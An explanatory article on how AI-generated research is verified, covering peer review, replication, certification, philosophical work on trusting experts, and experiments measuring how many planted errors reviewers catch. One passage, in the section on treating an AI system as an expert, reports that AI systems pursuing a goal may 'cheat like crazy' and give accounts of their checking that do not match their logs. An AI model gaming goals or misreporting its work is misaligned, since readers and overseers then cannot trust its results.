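# Verifying AI-generated research through peer review, research teams and expert certification

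## Checking, vouching, replicating and certifying a research result

Verifying research means finding out whether a reported result holds. Researchers have long divided this work among themselves and others, because many results are beyond what one person can check. Journals ask specialists to assess a paper before publishing it, each member of a large team vouches for their own part, a second laboratory repeats an experiment, a computer program checks a proof line by line, and a learned society or prize committee declares a question settled.

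Some results are too long for readers to check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, appeared in November 2026 as roughly 17 million lines of computer code. Other results are too specialised. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, Fields Medal winner Peter Scholze turned in 2020 to a community of people who write proofs as computer code, because nobody else knew his area well enough to confirm his argument. Half a year later, they had found it correct. Cost can also prevent checking, since few readers of a clinical trial could afford to run it again.

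AI systems are adding to the number of papers that need checking. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) examined all 32,944 mathematics papers posted between 1 March and 20 August 2026 on arXiv, where mathematicians share papers before publication. The share of papers disclosing a substantive use of AI, such as help in constructing a proof, rose from 1.39% in March to 14.09% in the first twenty days of August. These figures exclude undisclosed use. They also rely on an AI model's classification of the disclosures, which was still being checked by hand. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, most of them without independent verification, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

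### Why length matters

If a mathematician gets each step of a proof right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, every step of a 500-step proof will be right with probability 0.999^500, or about 0.61. For a 5,000-step proof, the probability falls below 0.01. To raise it to 0.99 for a 500-step proof, the mathematician would have to make only about one error in 50,000 steps.

Dividing a 500-step proof among five readers does not by itself make the proof more likely to be sound. Each 100-step part is sound with a probability of about 0.90, but the theorem needs all five parts, so the probability for the whole proof is still about 0.61. If a second reader finds four in every five wrong steps and the author repairs them, the error rate falls from one in 1,000 steps to one in 5,000, and the probability for the whole proof rises to about 0.90.

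Real proofs are usually more robust than this chain. *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (2020) agrees that confidence along any single path of argument decays exponentially, but treats a proof as a network where many paths lead to the same claim. If readers also reason backwards, from a well-supported conclusion to the steps that would explain it, they can become nearly certain of the whole proof while still doubting any given step. A wrong step may also be fixable. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, a reviewer found a significant flaw, and Wiles fixed it after another year's work, as Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* recounts.

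Errors also tend to cluster rather than occur independently, which makes a given proof more likely to be free of errors but makes the damage worse when it isn't. One sign error in the OpenAI batch invalidated an argument in one manuscript and spoiled two others that relied on it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. The figure of 0.61 therefore illustrates how small doubts accumulate and is not an estimate for any actual proof.

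### Five different acts

People say a result "has been verified" to mean different things. *Checking*, or verification in the strict sense, means examining a result's steps, data or code to see whether they support the claim. *Vouching* means taking responsibility for a claim in front of others, whether or not one has checked all of it.

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) states the norm in mathematics that a paper's authors understand the argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. It was published by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel of mathematicians formed in September 2026. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests that larger groups name who did what, as laboratory scientists do. Where roles are not distinct, it says the authors should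 collectively understand the paper in detail and answer for its claims. It adds that neither a computer-checked proof nor a check by an AI system relieves them of this responsibility.

Some disciplines swap the meanings of *reproduction* and *replication*. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) set out definitions meant for all fields. To reproduce a result is to rerun the original code on the original data and see whether the same numbers come out. To replicate it is to ask the same question with new data, usually by similar methods. *Certification* is a declaration by a recognised person or body that others may rely on the result. A drug regulator's approval is one example. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports another, a statement about the Riemann proof with the words "We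 hereby certify", issued by two organisations behind Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs.

A hypothetical example shows how a result can be vouched for, reproduced and certified, yet fail to replicate. Four researchers report, from the records of 600 patients, that people who took a certain supplement before hip surgery left hospital 1.4 days earlier than people who did not. All four vouch for the paper by signing it, though only one has ever opened the analysis code. A graduate student elsewhere downloads the data and code, runs the analysis and gets 1.4 days, so the result reproduces. A surgeons' society then certifies the result by writing the supplement into its guidelines. Later, a hospital in another country gives the supplement to 900 new patients and finds no difference, so the replication fails.

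Nobody knows yet whether the paper contains an error. The second hospital may send everyone home on the fifth day whatever their condition, in which case the supplement could not have made a difference. According to the National Academies, a failed replication can result from a mistake, bias or fraud, but it can also reveal a previously unknown source of variation, and telling these apart takes further work.

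In the invented case, a statistician reads the code and finds that it counts patients who died in hospital as discharged on the day they died. More of those patients had taken the supplement. The student's rerun could not have caught this error because it used the same code. Checking came last of the five acts, after the signatures, the successful rerun and the paper's inclusion in the guidelines.

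### Correct, new, important, honestly reported

What a check assesses also matters. A reader may want to know whether a result is correct, new or important, or whether its authors have told the truth about how they got it. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others.

In January 2026 an AI system solved number 728 of the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which a website now collects. The problem is in number theory, and the system's proof was written in the proof-checking language Lean, which gave good grounds for thinking it correct. To check whether the solution was new, a forum participant called KoishiChan, who had a record of finding older solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched for an earlier one and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) notes that one might still exist. The claim that the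 system had worked alone depended on honest reporting, and the mathematician Terence Tao helped to settle opinion by vouching for its autonomy. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) classes the problem as open but minor, and says that it was solved with known methods.

When people speak of checking a result, most mean checking its **correctness**. Readers could once judge this partly by style, because bad mathematicians tended to write badly and stress the wrong things. Tao told Live Science that AI has "broken that signal", because its arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong. About 42% of the main results in the OpenAI batch came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the batch to be right or fixable, but he was worried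 about the more than half that had no Lean proof.

**Novelty** is easier to disprove than to prove, because a single earlier paper shows that a result is not new, while no search can fully show that it is. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The solutions were genuine, but other people had already published them. The keeper of the website listing the problems explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that dealt with 13 Erdős problems, of which five solutions seemed new and eight turned out to be in the literature already. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) reports a run of AI systems on open questions in Banach space theory, a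 branch of analysis. The run recorded 126 full solutions, but also 140 questions that earlier papers had answered outright and 116 whose answers followed from earlier papers. The paper describes its claims of novelty as provisional.

Deciding whether a result is important takes a specialist's judgement, which a proof-checking program cannot supply. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the OpenAI manuscripts close to his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

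**Honest reporting** covers what the authors did and what they left out. AGMAI asks AI companies to publish the model's name, the prompts, the time taken, the estimated cost and the number of comparable problems on which the model failed. According to IBTimes Australia, OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems, but not the prompts or the model's name. Sutherland also wanted the unsolved problems published.

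How much unreported failures matter depends on the field. In mathematics, a valid proof stays valid however many attempts failed before it, so omitting the failures mainly misleads readers about what the system can do. In a statistical study, the failures also affect how strongly the evidence supports the reported success. Someone who tests twenty useless treatments, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive in each test, has about a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. If the paper reports only that success, its conclusion can be worthless even if every number in it is accurate.

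### The path of a paper

Researchers usually begin by posting a finished manuscript as a *preprint*, which anyone can read but no journal has yet assessed. Sites such as arXiv screen preprints for subject and basic form but do not referee them. Colleagues may read the preprint and write to the author. Mathematicians also give talks and answer questions about their significant work, practices that AGMAI counts among the field's norms.

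The author then submits the paper to a journal. An editor, often a working researcher in the same field, decides whether it deserves specialists' time. Many papers are rejected at this stage. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who found one paper from the OpenAI batch so unintelligible that, as an editor, he would have sent it "straight into the bin".

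In *peer review*, the editor sends a paper that passes initial screening to reviewers (also called referees), typically two or three unpaid specialists whose names the author does not learn. The reviewers write reports and recommend that the journal accept the paper, ask for changes or reject it, but the editor decides. Authors asked for changes revise the paper and reply to the reports point by point, sometimes over several rounds. The process takes months, and it can take years for a major mathematical result. An author whose paper is rejected can try another journal. In computer science, conferences handle much of the peer review, with fixed deadlines and a committee instead of an editor.

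A published result can still be wrong. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) says that mathematicians in practice treat a proof as a sequence of arguments that convinces an educated reader. Educated readers have accepted proofs that later turned out to be flawed. If an error does not undermine a paper's main claim, the journal publishes a correction. If it does, or if the authors behaved dishonestly, the journal retracts the paper, which normally stays online with a notice attached. The Retraction Watch database lists over 66,000 retractions.

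OpenAI instead posted its manuscripts in its own public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, although AGMAI had recommended scholarly repositories outside any AI company's control. A day later, it withdrew three of them over the sign error and revised fourteen more. The correction was quick, but it came after the announcement, and no editor or reviewer had checked the manuscripts before OpenAI posted them.

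### AI-assisted and AI-generated research

In *AI-assisted research*, people direct the work and use an AI system for part of it. In *AI-generated research*, an AI system did most of the work, including the central argument or analysis. Most disclosed AI use in mathematics is still AI-assisted research. Jin and colleagues found disclosures in 3,575 papers, of which 2,108 reported help with language and formatting and 1,225 reported help with constructing proofs. The 1,225 papers cannot all be assumed to be AI-generated, since a paper would presumably be included even if AI helped with only a single lemma.

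*AutoResearch AI* (2026) uses a finer scale of five levels, including one at which AI carries out substantive parts of the research while people keep the authority to verify and accept the results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has six levels, and calls for reporting a system's autonomy separately from its reliability and from the significance of what it finds. That seems right, because who did the work and who can answer for it are separate questions. For example, a mathematician may come to understand every line of a proof that an AI system produced. AGMAI accordingly sorts papers by whether some mathematician fully understands the result. If so, the paper should go through preprint, journal and talks like any other. If nobody does yet, the company that releases it takes on extra duties, such as having the proof formalised (written in a language like Lean) as far as possible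 and paying for the work of making sense of it.

In mathematics, AI systems solved minor Erdős problems in January 2026 and later produced a counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which was nearly 80 years old. In July, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in dimension three. In September, OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, amid questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished work, which Axios describes in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The 722 manuscripts and the Riemann proof followed. In First Proof, a more controlled test with ten unpublished research problems, AI systems produced solutions to seven that passed independent expert refereeing, as Jin and colleagues report. The output is harder to count in empirical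 science. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a survey across disciplines, finds some of the clearest evidence of rapid improvement in mathematics and computer science. In other fields, much of what AI systems supply is patterns in large datasets and hypotheses that might explain them. Each of these still needs to be tested by experiment or trial, and Cory-Wright argues in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that laboratories and clinics cannot speed up enough to keep pace with the hypotheses.

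## Relying on experts for what one cannot check

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read the studies, and many could not judge them if they did. Philosophers call this *epistemic dependence*, which means having good reason to believe something only because others have the evidence for it. Scientists depend on others in this way for most of the work they cite, as does anyone who accepts a proof that runs to millions of lines of code.

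### Hardwig's argument

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, set out to show that such beliefs can be rational and can even amount to knowledge. He counts as evidence anything that helps to establish the truth of a claim, whether a fact or a sound argument. Call the claim p, the expert A and the layperson B. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. A has evidence for p, and B has none.
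2. B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, because B has grounds for thinking that A carried out the necessary inquiry.
3. Anyone who has good reasons to believe that another person has good reasons to believe p also has good reasons to believe p.
4. So B has good reasons to believe p without having evidence for it.
5. Researchers depend on one another in the same way, and could not have reached many of their results otherwise.
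6. So, unless most research fails to produce knowledge, either a person can know p without having the evidence, or a group can know p when no member knows it alone.

According to Rolin's *Trust in Science*, Hardwig returned to the third premise in "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991) and defended it as the *principle of testimony*. This principle gives B an odd kind of reason to believe p. B has learned about A's reliability, but hearing of A's work does not strengthen the case for p itself. If ten people each believe that a bridge is safe on the word of the next, someone at the end of the line must have inspected it.

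Hardwig applies this even to a B who has not done the inquiry, could never learn to do it, and cannot assess or understand A's evidence. He believed in relativity, though he had struggled with first-year calculus and thought he might never be able to follow the evidence for it. His main defence is that the alternative is absurd, because if people could rationally believe only what they had evidence for, the members of a society would become less rational as that society found out more.

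For knowledge, the principle is easy to defend. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, points out that nobody can know a falsehood, so if A knows p, then p is true. If B knows that A knows p, B can work out that p is true, and so know it too. The version about good reasons is harder to defend, because good reasons usually leave some doubt, and doubts add up. Suppose a belief needs 90% confidence to count as well founded. A's evidence makes p 90% likely, and B is 90% sure that A has such evidence. B can then be only 81% confident in p (0.9 × 0.9), plus a little for the chance that p is true even if A has no such evidence. With one more intermediary of the same quality, the figure falls to about 73%. The principle is safest when the chain is short or every link is very strong.

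Hardwig calls Kant's advice to think for oneself a "romantic ideal" when taken as a general policy. He argues that B may raise objections, but only someone with A's expertise can judge whether they are any good, and B may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems right. B can reasonably refuse to defer if A has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to A's peers, who can test A's arguments for themselves. When the best experts disagree, Hardwig thinks B should suspend belief or admit to choosing on non-rational grounds.

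Experts depend on other experts too. Suppose a geochemist knows that a layer of volcanic ash is 1.2 million years old. A field geologist takes this on trust and knows that a skeleton lay undisturbed beneath the ash, so the skeleton must be at least as old. An anatomist knows which species it belongs to. A fourth researcher combines the age and the species, concludes that the species existed at least 1.2 million years ago, and tells a textbook writer. Hardwig describes an abstract chain of this form and asks who knows the conclusion, since nobody in the chain has all the evidence. The fourth researcher and the textbook writer may know it at second hand, or they may be entitled to say only "we know", not "I know". Hardwig leaves the choice to the reader but suggests that the second option may be easier to accept.

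### What the expert must be like

The principle of testimony does not explain how B could come to have good reasons for believing that A has good reasons for believing p. Hardwig answered in 1991 that B's belief is only as reliable as A's character. In Rolin's summary, A must be truthful about believing p and about having good reasons for it. A must also be competent enough to know what counts as a good reason in the field, conscientious, and capable of sound self-assessment. An honest and careful researcher who cannot soundly assess her own knowledge will report things she does not know.

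Fraud can end a career, so researchers have a self-interested reason to be honest. Hardwig thought this could reduce the need for good character but never remove it, because no institution is "people-proof". Rolin adds two objections to relying on self-interest, both from the philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold. Peer reviewers do not audit every stage of a study, so they miss some misconduct, and when misconduct is caught, universities and journals can often punish it only locally. Rolin also discusses Torsten Wilholt, who argues that relying on scientists always involves relying on their moral judgement. A toxicologist who declares a chemical safe has decided how large a risk of being wrong is acceptable, and anyone who takes her word accepts that decision.

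### Is such trust blind?

Hardwig wrote of a "blindness" in knowledge of this kind. Kappel explains that he meant the reasons supporting B's belief may include some that B does not have. This follows from the definition of epistemic dependence, so a critic need not deny it. Hardwig also thought that scientists often have no first-hand grounds for believing that colleagues in other specialties are trustworthy, but this claim is open to challenge. Kappel points to work by Jonathan Adler and Alvin Goldman that suggests Hardwig was too pessimistic on this point. Prijic-Samarzija (2003) similarly argues that justified trust cannot be uncritical and must rest on some evidence, though she accepts that people's dependence on one another is a reason to demand less evidence.

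Research on working scientists mostly supports the critics. Susann Wagenknecht's study of research groups, as Rolin reports it, found that scientists seldom believe a colleague on personal trust alone. They ask questions and compare the answers with what they already know. Wagenknecht calls scientists' dependence on a colleague *translucent* when they have the expertise to do the colleague's work but have left it to the colleague, and *opaque* when they lack it. A chemist who lets a colleague run the measurements will notice an impossible melting point, whereas a patient reading a scan report usually has no such check.

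Even a patient can ask around, and Hardwig considered this in 1985 with the example of asking several doctors about the local cardiologists. He replied that the patient would still depend on experts, only more of them, and that a layperson's own questions would expose only the more obvious quacks. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the patient's trust is blind. Someone who has asked three doctors has better grounds for choosing a cardiologist than someone who picked a name from a list.

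Kappel takes a position in between. He argues that B can know p by taking A's word, without any proof that A is trustworthy, provided that A is competent and sincere and that B's trust is *discriminating* and *defeater-sensitive*. Discriminating trust tends to pick out trustworthy sources, and trust is defeater-sensitive if B would drop the belief given strong enough evidence against p or against A's trustworthiness. B need not select the sources personally. A student who believes her lecturers unless she finds reason to doubt them can learn a great deal if her university hires carefully. This explains how knowledge can spread among people who have never checked each other's records. But the student may be unable to tell whether her university does hire carefully.

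### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked what a layperson can do when two supposed experts disagree, the case in which Hardwig recommended suspending belief. He listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rival's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by other experts, including credentials such as degrees
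- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Laypeople often cannot judge an expert's arguments directly because they don't understand the premises, but they can watch how experts debate each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps changing the subject, that is some indication of who knows more. Goldman was wary of relying on this, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can seem better informed than they are. When other experts agree with one side, a layperson also has to consider whether they reached their views independently.

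He thought track records might be the best evidence. Laypeople can eventually check some claims that they couldn't judge when the expert made them. Few people can calculate when an eclipse will occur, but on the day anyone can look up and see whether the astronomer was right.

Using these kinds of evidence well takes some expertise. To compare two scientists' credentials, for instance, a layperson has to know which journals and learned societies are serious.

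### Putting an AI system in the expert's place

Competence is the easiest of Hardwig's four conditions for an AI system to meet, at least in particular areas, as the First Proof results suggest. But competence in one task may not carry over to another. In *Contextual Trust*, Kearns (2022) describes lending his car to a friend who had learned to drive in the suburbs. After the friend went the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco, Kearns let him drive alone only near home. A mathematician might similarly rely on a system to prove inequalities, but not to decide whether a result is new.

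Researchers can also measure how well an AI system judges its own accuracy. They can ask it to state its confidence in each of several hundred answers, then check whether about nine in ten of the answers it rated at 90% are correct. As with competence, a good result in one area may not hold in another.

Truthfulness is harder to establish, because Hardwig's condition requires the expert to believe what she says, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems believe anything. A weaker substitute is to require that a system's account of its work match what it did. AI systems may not meet even this requirement. Tao told Live Science that, given a goal, they "will cheat like crazy" to achieve it. If a system reports that it has checked every case, a reader would want to check that claim against the log.

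A conscientious researcher rechecks a calculation that nobody else will look at. A developer can train an AI system to do the same and count how often it does. Some less conscientious people are careful because they fear disgrace, but that fear has no obvious counterpart in a system with no career to lose. The company behind the system does have a reputation to protect, which may be one reason OpenAI withdrew its faulty manuscripts so quickly.

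Goldman's evidence from argument suffers most, because readers have lost a signal that Tao described. They could once use the quality of the writing as a cue without following every step. Live Science reported that leading mathematicians who tested OpenAI's o4-mini at a meeting in 2025 were amazed by how much it sounded like one of them. Ken Ono, who was there, acknowledged that its convincing answers might be wrong. A system can also produce equally fluent cases for and against p, and answer any objection at once, so the smoothness that a layperson might notice in a debate is now weak evidence of expertise.

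An argument is still evidence for a reader who can check it directly, and some AI results are easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture is, roughly, that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed. A reader with an algebra program can confirm a counterexample, regardless of who found it or how it was written up, by verifying that the map is of the right kind and that it sends two different points to the same place.

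Agreement between AI systems is weak evidence if they share faults. Appraisal by human experts is as valuable as before, but it takes time that specialists are already short of. Benchmark scores are easier to obtain and look like credentials, but they may support fewer conclusions than a person's credentials do. An examiner can infer from a student's good exam that she probably knows the rest of the course, because people who can answer the exam questions usually do. Nobody has shown that the same inference works for AI systems in general.

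The interests that matter are now largely the developer's. It gains from impressive results and decides which ones to announce. Outsiders can take this into account without understanding any mathematics.

Track records remain the most useful of the five, provided that they include the failures. Readers can better judge OpenAI's manuscripts if they know how many problems the company posed. A good record also takes a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that a system errs in fewer than 1% of its results, one would need to check about 300 randomly chosen results and find them all correct, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Strictly speaking, each new version of the system would need a new record.

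### Testimony or instrument reading

People also rely on thermometers for things they could not find out alone, but they would not describe this as believing what someone told them. Whether AI output is more like a colleague's statement or a thermometer reading affects what a user needs before believing it.

There is a good case for calling a chatbot's answers testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes testimony as a speaker's telling or asserting something, where asserting it means representing it as true. A chatbot's answers have this form and can be about almost any subject. A user can also ask for the grounds or raise an objection, much as Wagenknecht's scientists do with each other, which is impossible with a pressure gauge. Much of what a chatbot produces also derives from what people have written, so a student who learns a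 standard theorem from one is arguably receiving mathematicians' testimony by an unusual route.

The case against starts from Annette Baier's distinction between trusting and merely relying, which both Rolin and Kearns discuss. People can be disappointed when something they relied on fails, but they can justly feel betrayed when a person they trusted lets them down, because trust assumes goodwill on the other side. A mathematician who loses a year's work to a false lemma from a chatbot may be furious with it, but it is hard to see how the chatbot could have betrayed him. A colleague who sent him the lemma and lied about having checked it would have betrayed him.

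Kearns uses the word less strictly, adapting C. Thi Nguyen's idea that to trust something is to rely on it while no longer questioning it. People can trust software in this sense, and the danger is that they stop questioning it too soon. One possible result is what Kappel calls *trust-based super-credence*, which means believing something more firmly than one's own evidence warrants because one trusts the source. He thinks this can be legitimate if the source is reliable and the conditions on trust hold. It is a mistake when the source is fluent but unreliable.

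How much it matters whether a claim comes from a colleague or an AI system depends on one's theory of testimony. Faulkner's *Testimony and Trust* argues that trust is theoretically important only on the assurance theory. Roughly, this theory holds that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and so gives the hearer a reason to believe it. The reductive theory holds that people are so often biased, dishonest or incompetent that hearers always need some other support for what they hear. A reductionist could treat a colleague's report and an AI system's answer in much the same way, asking for the record of each. For an assurance theorist, the AI system's answer lacks what makes testimony worth having, which is a speaker who takes responsibility for its truth.

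Under the rules in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (Stoyanov and Ilieva, 2026), researchers may present a claim as warranted only after people have completed the checks it needs and at least one identifiable person has accepted responsibility for it, however much of the work a language model did. By definition, a language model cannot be that person. The responsible person must understand the essential chain of evidence but need not be able to reproduce every technical step.

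Those who favour the instrument view can explain why a result might deserve belief even if nobody can follow how the machine reached it. Computer simulations involve far too many steps for a person to survey, but Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that scientists can be justified in believing the results if a reliable process produces them. Scientists can support the claim that the process is reliable by testing the program, comparing its output with the world, checking whether the results survive changes to the model, looking at its past successes and failures, and drawing on expert knowledge. Kappel applies similar reasoning to human sources and compares relying on them with relying on memory or eyesight.

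Checking a tool against known results is harder when the tool is a language model working on an open research problem. Engineers can compare a simulation of airflow with measurements from a wind tunnel, but an open problem has no known answer. The model's record on solved problems is informative only if the open problems are similar to them, and they may well not be, since some are open because every familiar method failed.

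Hardwig's point about chains still applies. If a company announces a proof that nobody has read, readers believe the company and the company believes its system. If the system's output is testimony, the system has to be the expert at the end of the chain, and nobody yet knows how to establish that it is truthful or conscientious in Hardwig's sense. If the output is an instrument reading, the chain ends with the people who tested the system, whose evidence is about how often it goes wrong. That evidence can be a good reason to believe the result, though a weaker one than a mathematician having followed the proof. For now the instrument view looks safer, because it relies only on things people can measure. A named person still needs to answer for the claim, and she should say whether she is vouching for the proof or only for the system that produced it.

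## What peer reviewers check and how often they catch errors

Peer reviewers do less than laypeople expect, and many reviewers would say so. Laypeople usually assume that if a paper appears in a respected journal, at least one expert has gone through it and found nothing wrong.

Reviewers normally work to a deadline from the manuscript and perhaps some supplementary files. They can judge whether the question is interesting, whether the method could answer it, whether the reported results are plausible and whether the conclusions follow from them. They mostly have to take the results on trust. Sullivan (2024), who edits a surgical journal, writes in *Our system of Peer Review is flawed; how might AI help* that reviewers do not see the raw data, and that requests for it come only occasionally, after publication, when someone has concerns. Reviewers also seldom rerun an author's code, even when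 they could. They would probably have missed the error in the invented hip-surgery paper, whose code counted dead patients as discharged, because nothing in the text would have looked wrong.

Reviewers also miss some errors that they could find in a minute. Reports of clinical trials usually give the trial's number in a public registry. Of 38,001 such numbers in published papers, 215 (0.6%) match no entry in the registry. Many may be typing errors, but anyone who had tried to compare the paper with its registry entry would have noticed.

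### Refereeing a proof

In mathematics a referee could in principle do much better, because the paper contains all the evidence. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 87 journal editors and eight publisher employees, and collected more than a hundred referee reports and letters, to find out what happens in practice. The editors described checking a proof as slower and more tedious than reviewing in other fields, which may be why a mathematics paper often has only one referee. Published proofs leave out steps that the author considers routine, because a proof that included every step would be too long for anyone to take in. The referee has to work out the missing steps or trust that they can be worked out.

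Few referees check a paper line by line. Referees often know where a proof of a given type is likely to break, so they check those places in detail, along with anything else that looks suspicious. Greiffenhagen summarises Line Edslev Andersen's interviews with seven mathematicians, who described a similar approach. They compared a result with what they already knew, and typically checked it in detail only if it looked surprising or wrong. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it is likely to miss an error that leads to an expected result.

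Referees usually know who wrote the paper and take the author's record into account. According to Greiffenhagen's editors, a good record counts only in the areas where the author earned it, and authors who often publish sloppy work get a bad name. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) quotes a mathematician on refereeing a fifty-page paper by someone famous when other work is waiting. He is tempted to believe it is correct, and to think that "he's publishing it, not I, so it's his responsibility".

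Mathematicians disagree about how much checking a referee should do. Of the 13 editors Geist and colleagues surveyed, only about half expected referees to check every detail of a proof. They also quote the number theorist Melvyn Nathanson, who believes that most papers in most refereed journals have not really been refereed, because the referee reads the introduction, glances at the proofs and recommends publication if everything seems fine. At the other extreme, two referees spent a whole summer on Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem and emailed him questions every day. Surveys this small cannot show how common either kind of refereeing is. Geist and colleagues point out that readers cannot tell how closely a published paper was checked, because refereeing is anonymous and the paper includes no record of it. A mathematician who uses a theorem from the literature therefore does not know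 how carefully that paper, or the papers it relies on, were refereed.

Rejection can be equally poor evidence of whether a paper is correct, because a journal may reject it without checking the proof. Greiffenhagen (2023) describes how top mathematics journals first ask senior experts for a "quick opinion" on a paper's importance, and look for someone to check the proof only if the opinions are favourable.

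When referees do check a proof, they rarely find a straightforward mistake. More often they reach a passage they cannot follow and ask the author to fill the gap. Authors often succeed, which improves the paper. Occasionally an author cannot fill the gap and withdraws the paper. Greiffenhagen's editors accepted that peer review does not guarantee correctness, but still much preferred it to posting preprints alone. One referee said it "adds a bit of certainty".

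### Errors planted on purpose

To measure what share of errors reviewers catch, medical researchers have planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many the reviewers reported. They planted the errors because nobody knows how many an ordinary paper contains.

Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, invented a clinical trial in which intravenous propranolol supposedly relieved acute migraine. They put 10 major and 13 minor errors into the manuscript and sent it to all 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 returned a review. The reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors, and 68% failed to realise that the results did not support the conclusions. The 117 who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, the 67 who asked for revisions found 30%, and the 15 who would have accepted the paper found 17%.

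Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average. None found more than five, and 16% found none. The study's main purpose was to test two popular reforms: hiding the authors' identities from some reviewers and requiring some to sign their reports. Neither made a detectable difference to the number of weaknesses found, which averaged between 1.7 and 2.1 in every group.

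*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports the largest experiment, which used 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. The researchers sent them the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Some had attended a training session or worked through a training package after the first paper, but this had only a slight effect. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies of training for reviewers and concluded that it may slightly improve their ability to detect errors.

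The three experiments agree fairly well that a single medical reviewer reports roughly a quarter to a third of the serious errors in a paper. Reviewers probably notice more than they report, because someone who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. The figure also understates their value as a filter, since an editor needs only one good reason to reject a paper. In the migraine experiment, 117 of the 199 reviewers who made a recommendation recommended rejecting the paper. The other 82 would have published it or invited a revision, though it had ten major errors and described a trial that never took place.

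In another respect, the experiments overstate how well reviewers catch errors. All the planted errors were visible in the manuscript, and many real errors are not. The manuscripts also presumably contained far more errors than a typical paper, so reviewers had plenty of chances to become suspicious. Results from real papers give no reason to think that reviewers do better on them. *BMJ* and emergency-medicine reviewers may not be typical, but *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. Asking people to look for errors doesn't solve the problem either. When 260 volunteers, from medical students to professors, searched the tables and figures of one published article for discrepancies, they missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies, and 62% of the volunteers found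 none.

Journals usually have more than one reviewer per paper, but this helps less than one might expect because reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If each of three reviewers had an independent 30% chance of finding each error, together they would find 66% of the errors (1 − 0.7³). But some errors are much easier to spot than others. In Schroter's experiment, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed that the randomisation was biased, which was the most frequently detected error in all three papers. Suppose that any one reviewer has a 55% chance of finding each of the easier errors and a 5% chance of finding each of the harder ones, and that a paper contains equal numbers of both. The average is still 30%, but three reviewers would find about 53% of the errors, including 91% of the easy ones and 14% of the hard ones. Most of the errors they missed would be hard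 ones, which a fourth reviewer would probably miss too.

### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers of the same paper often reach different verdicts. This disagreement is not evidence that they miss errors, though critics sometimes cite it as further evidence that they do.

The best experiments on disagreement between reviewers come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that accepts roughly a quarter of submissions. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, gave 166 submissions to two committees that worked separately. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 26%. If each had accepted 22.5% of the papers at random, they would still have disagreed on only about 35%, because both would have rejected most of the papers. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected more than half.

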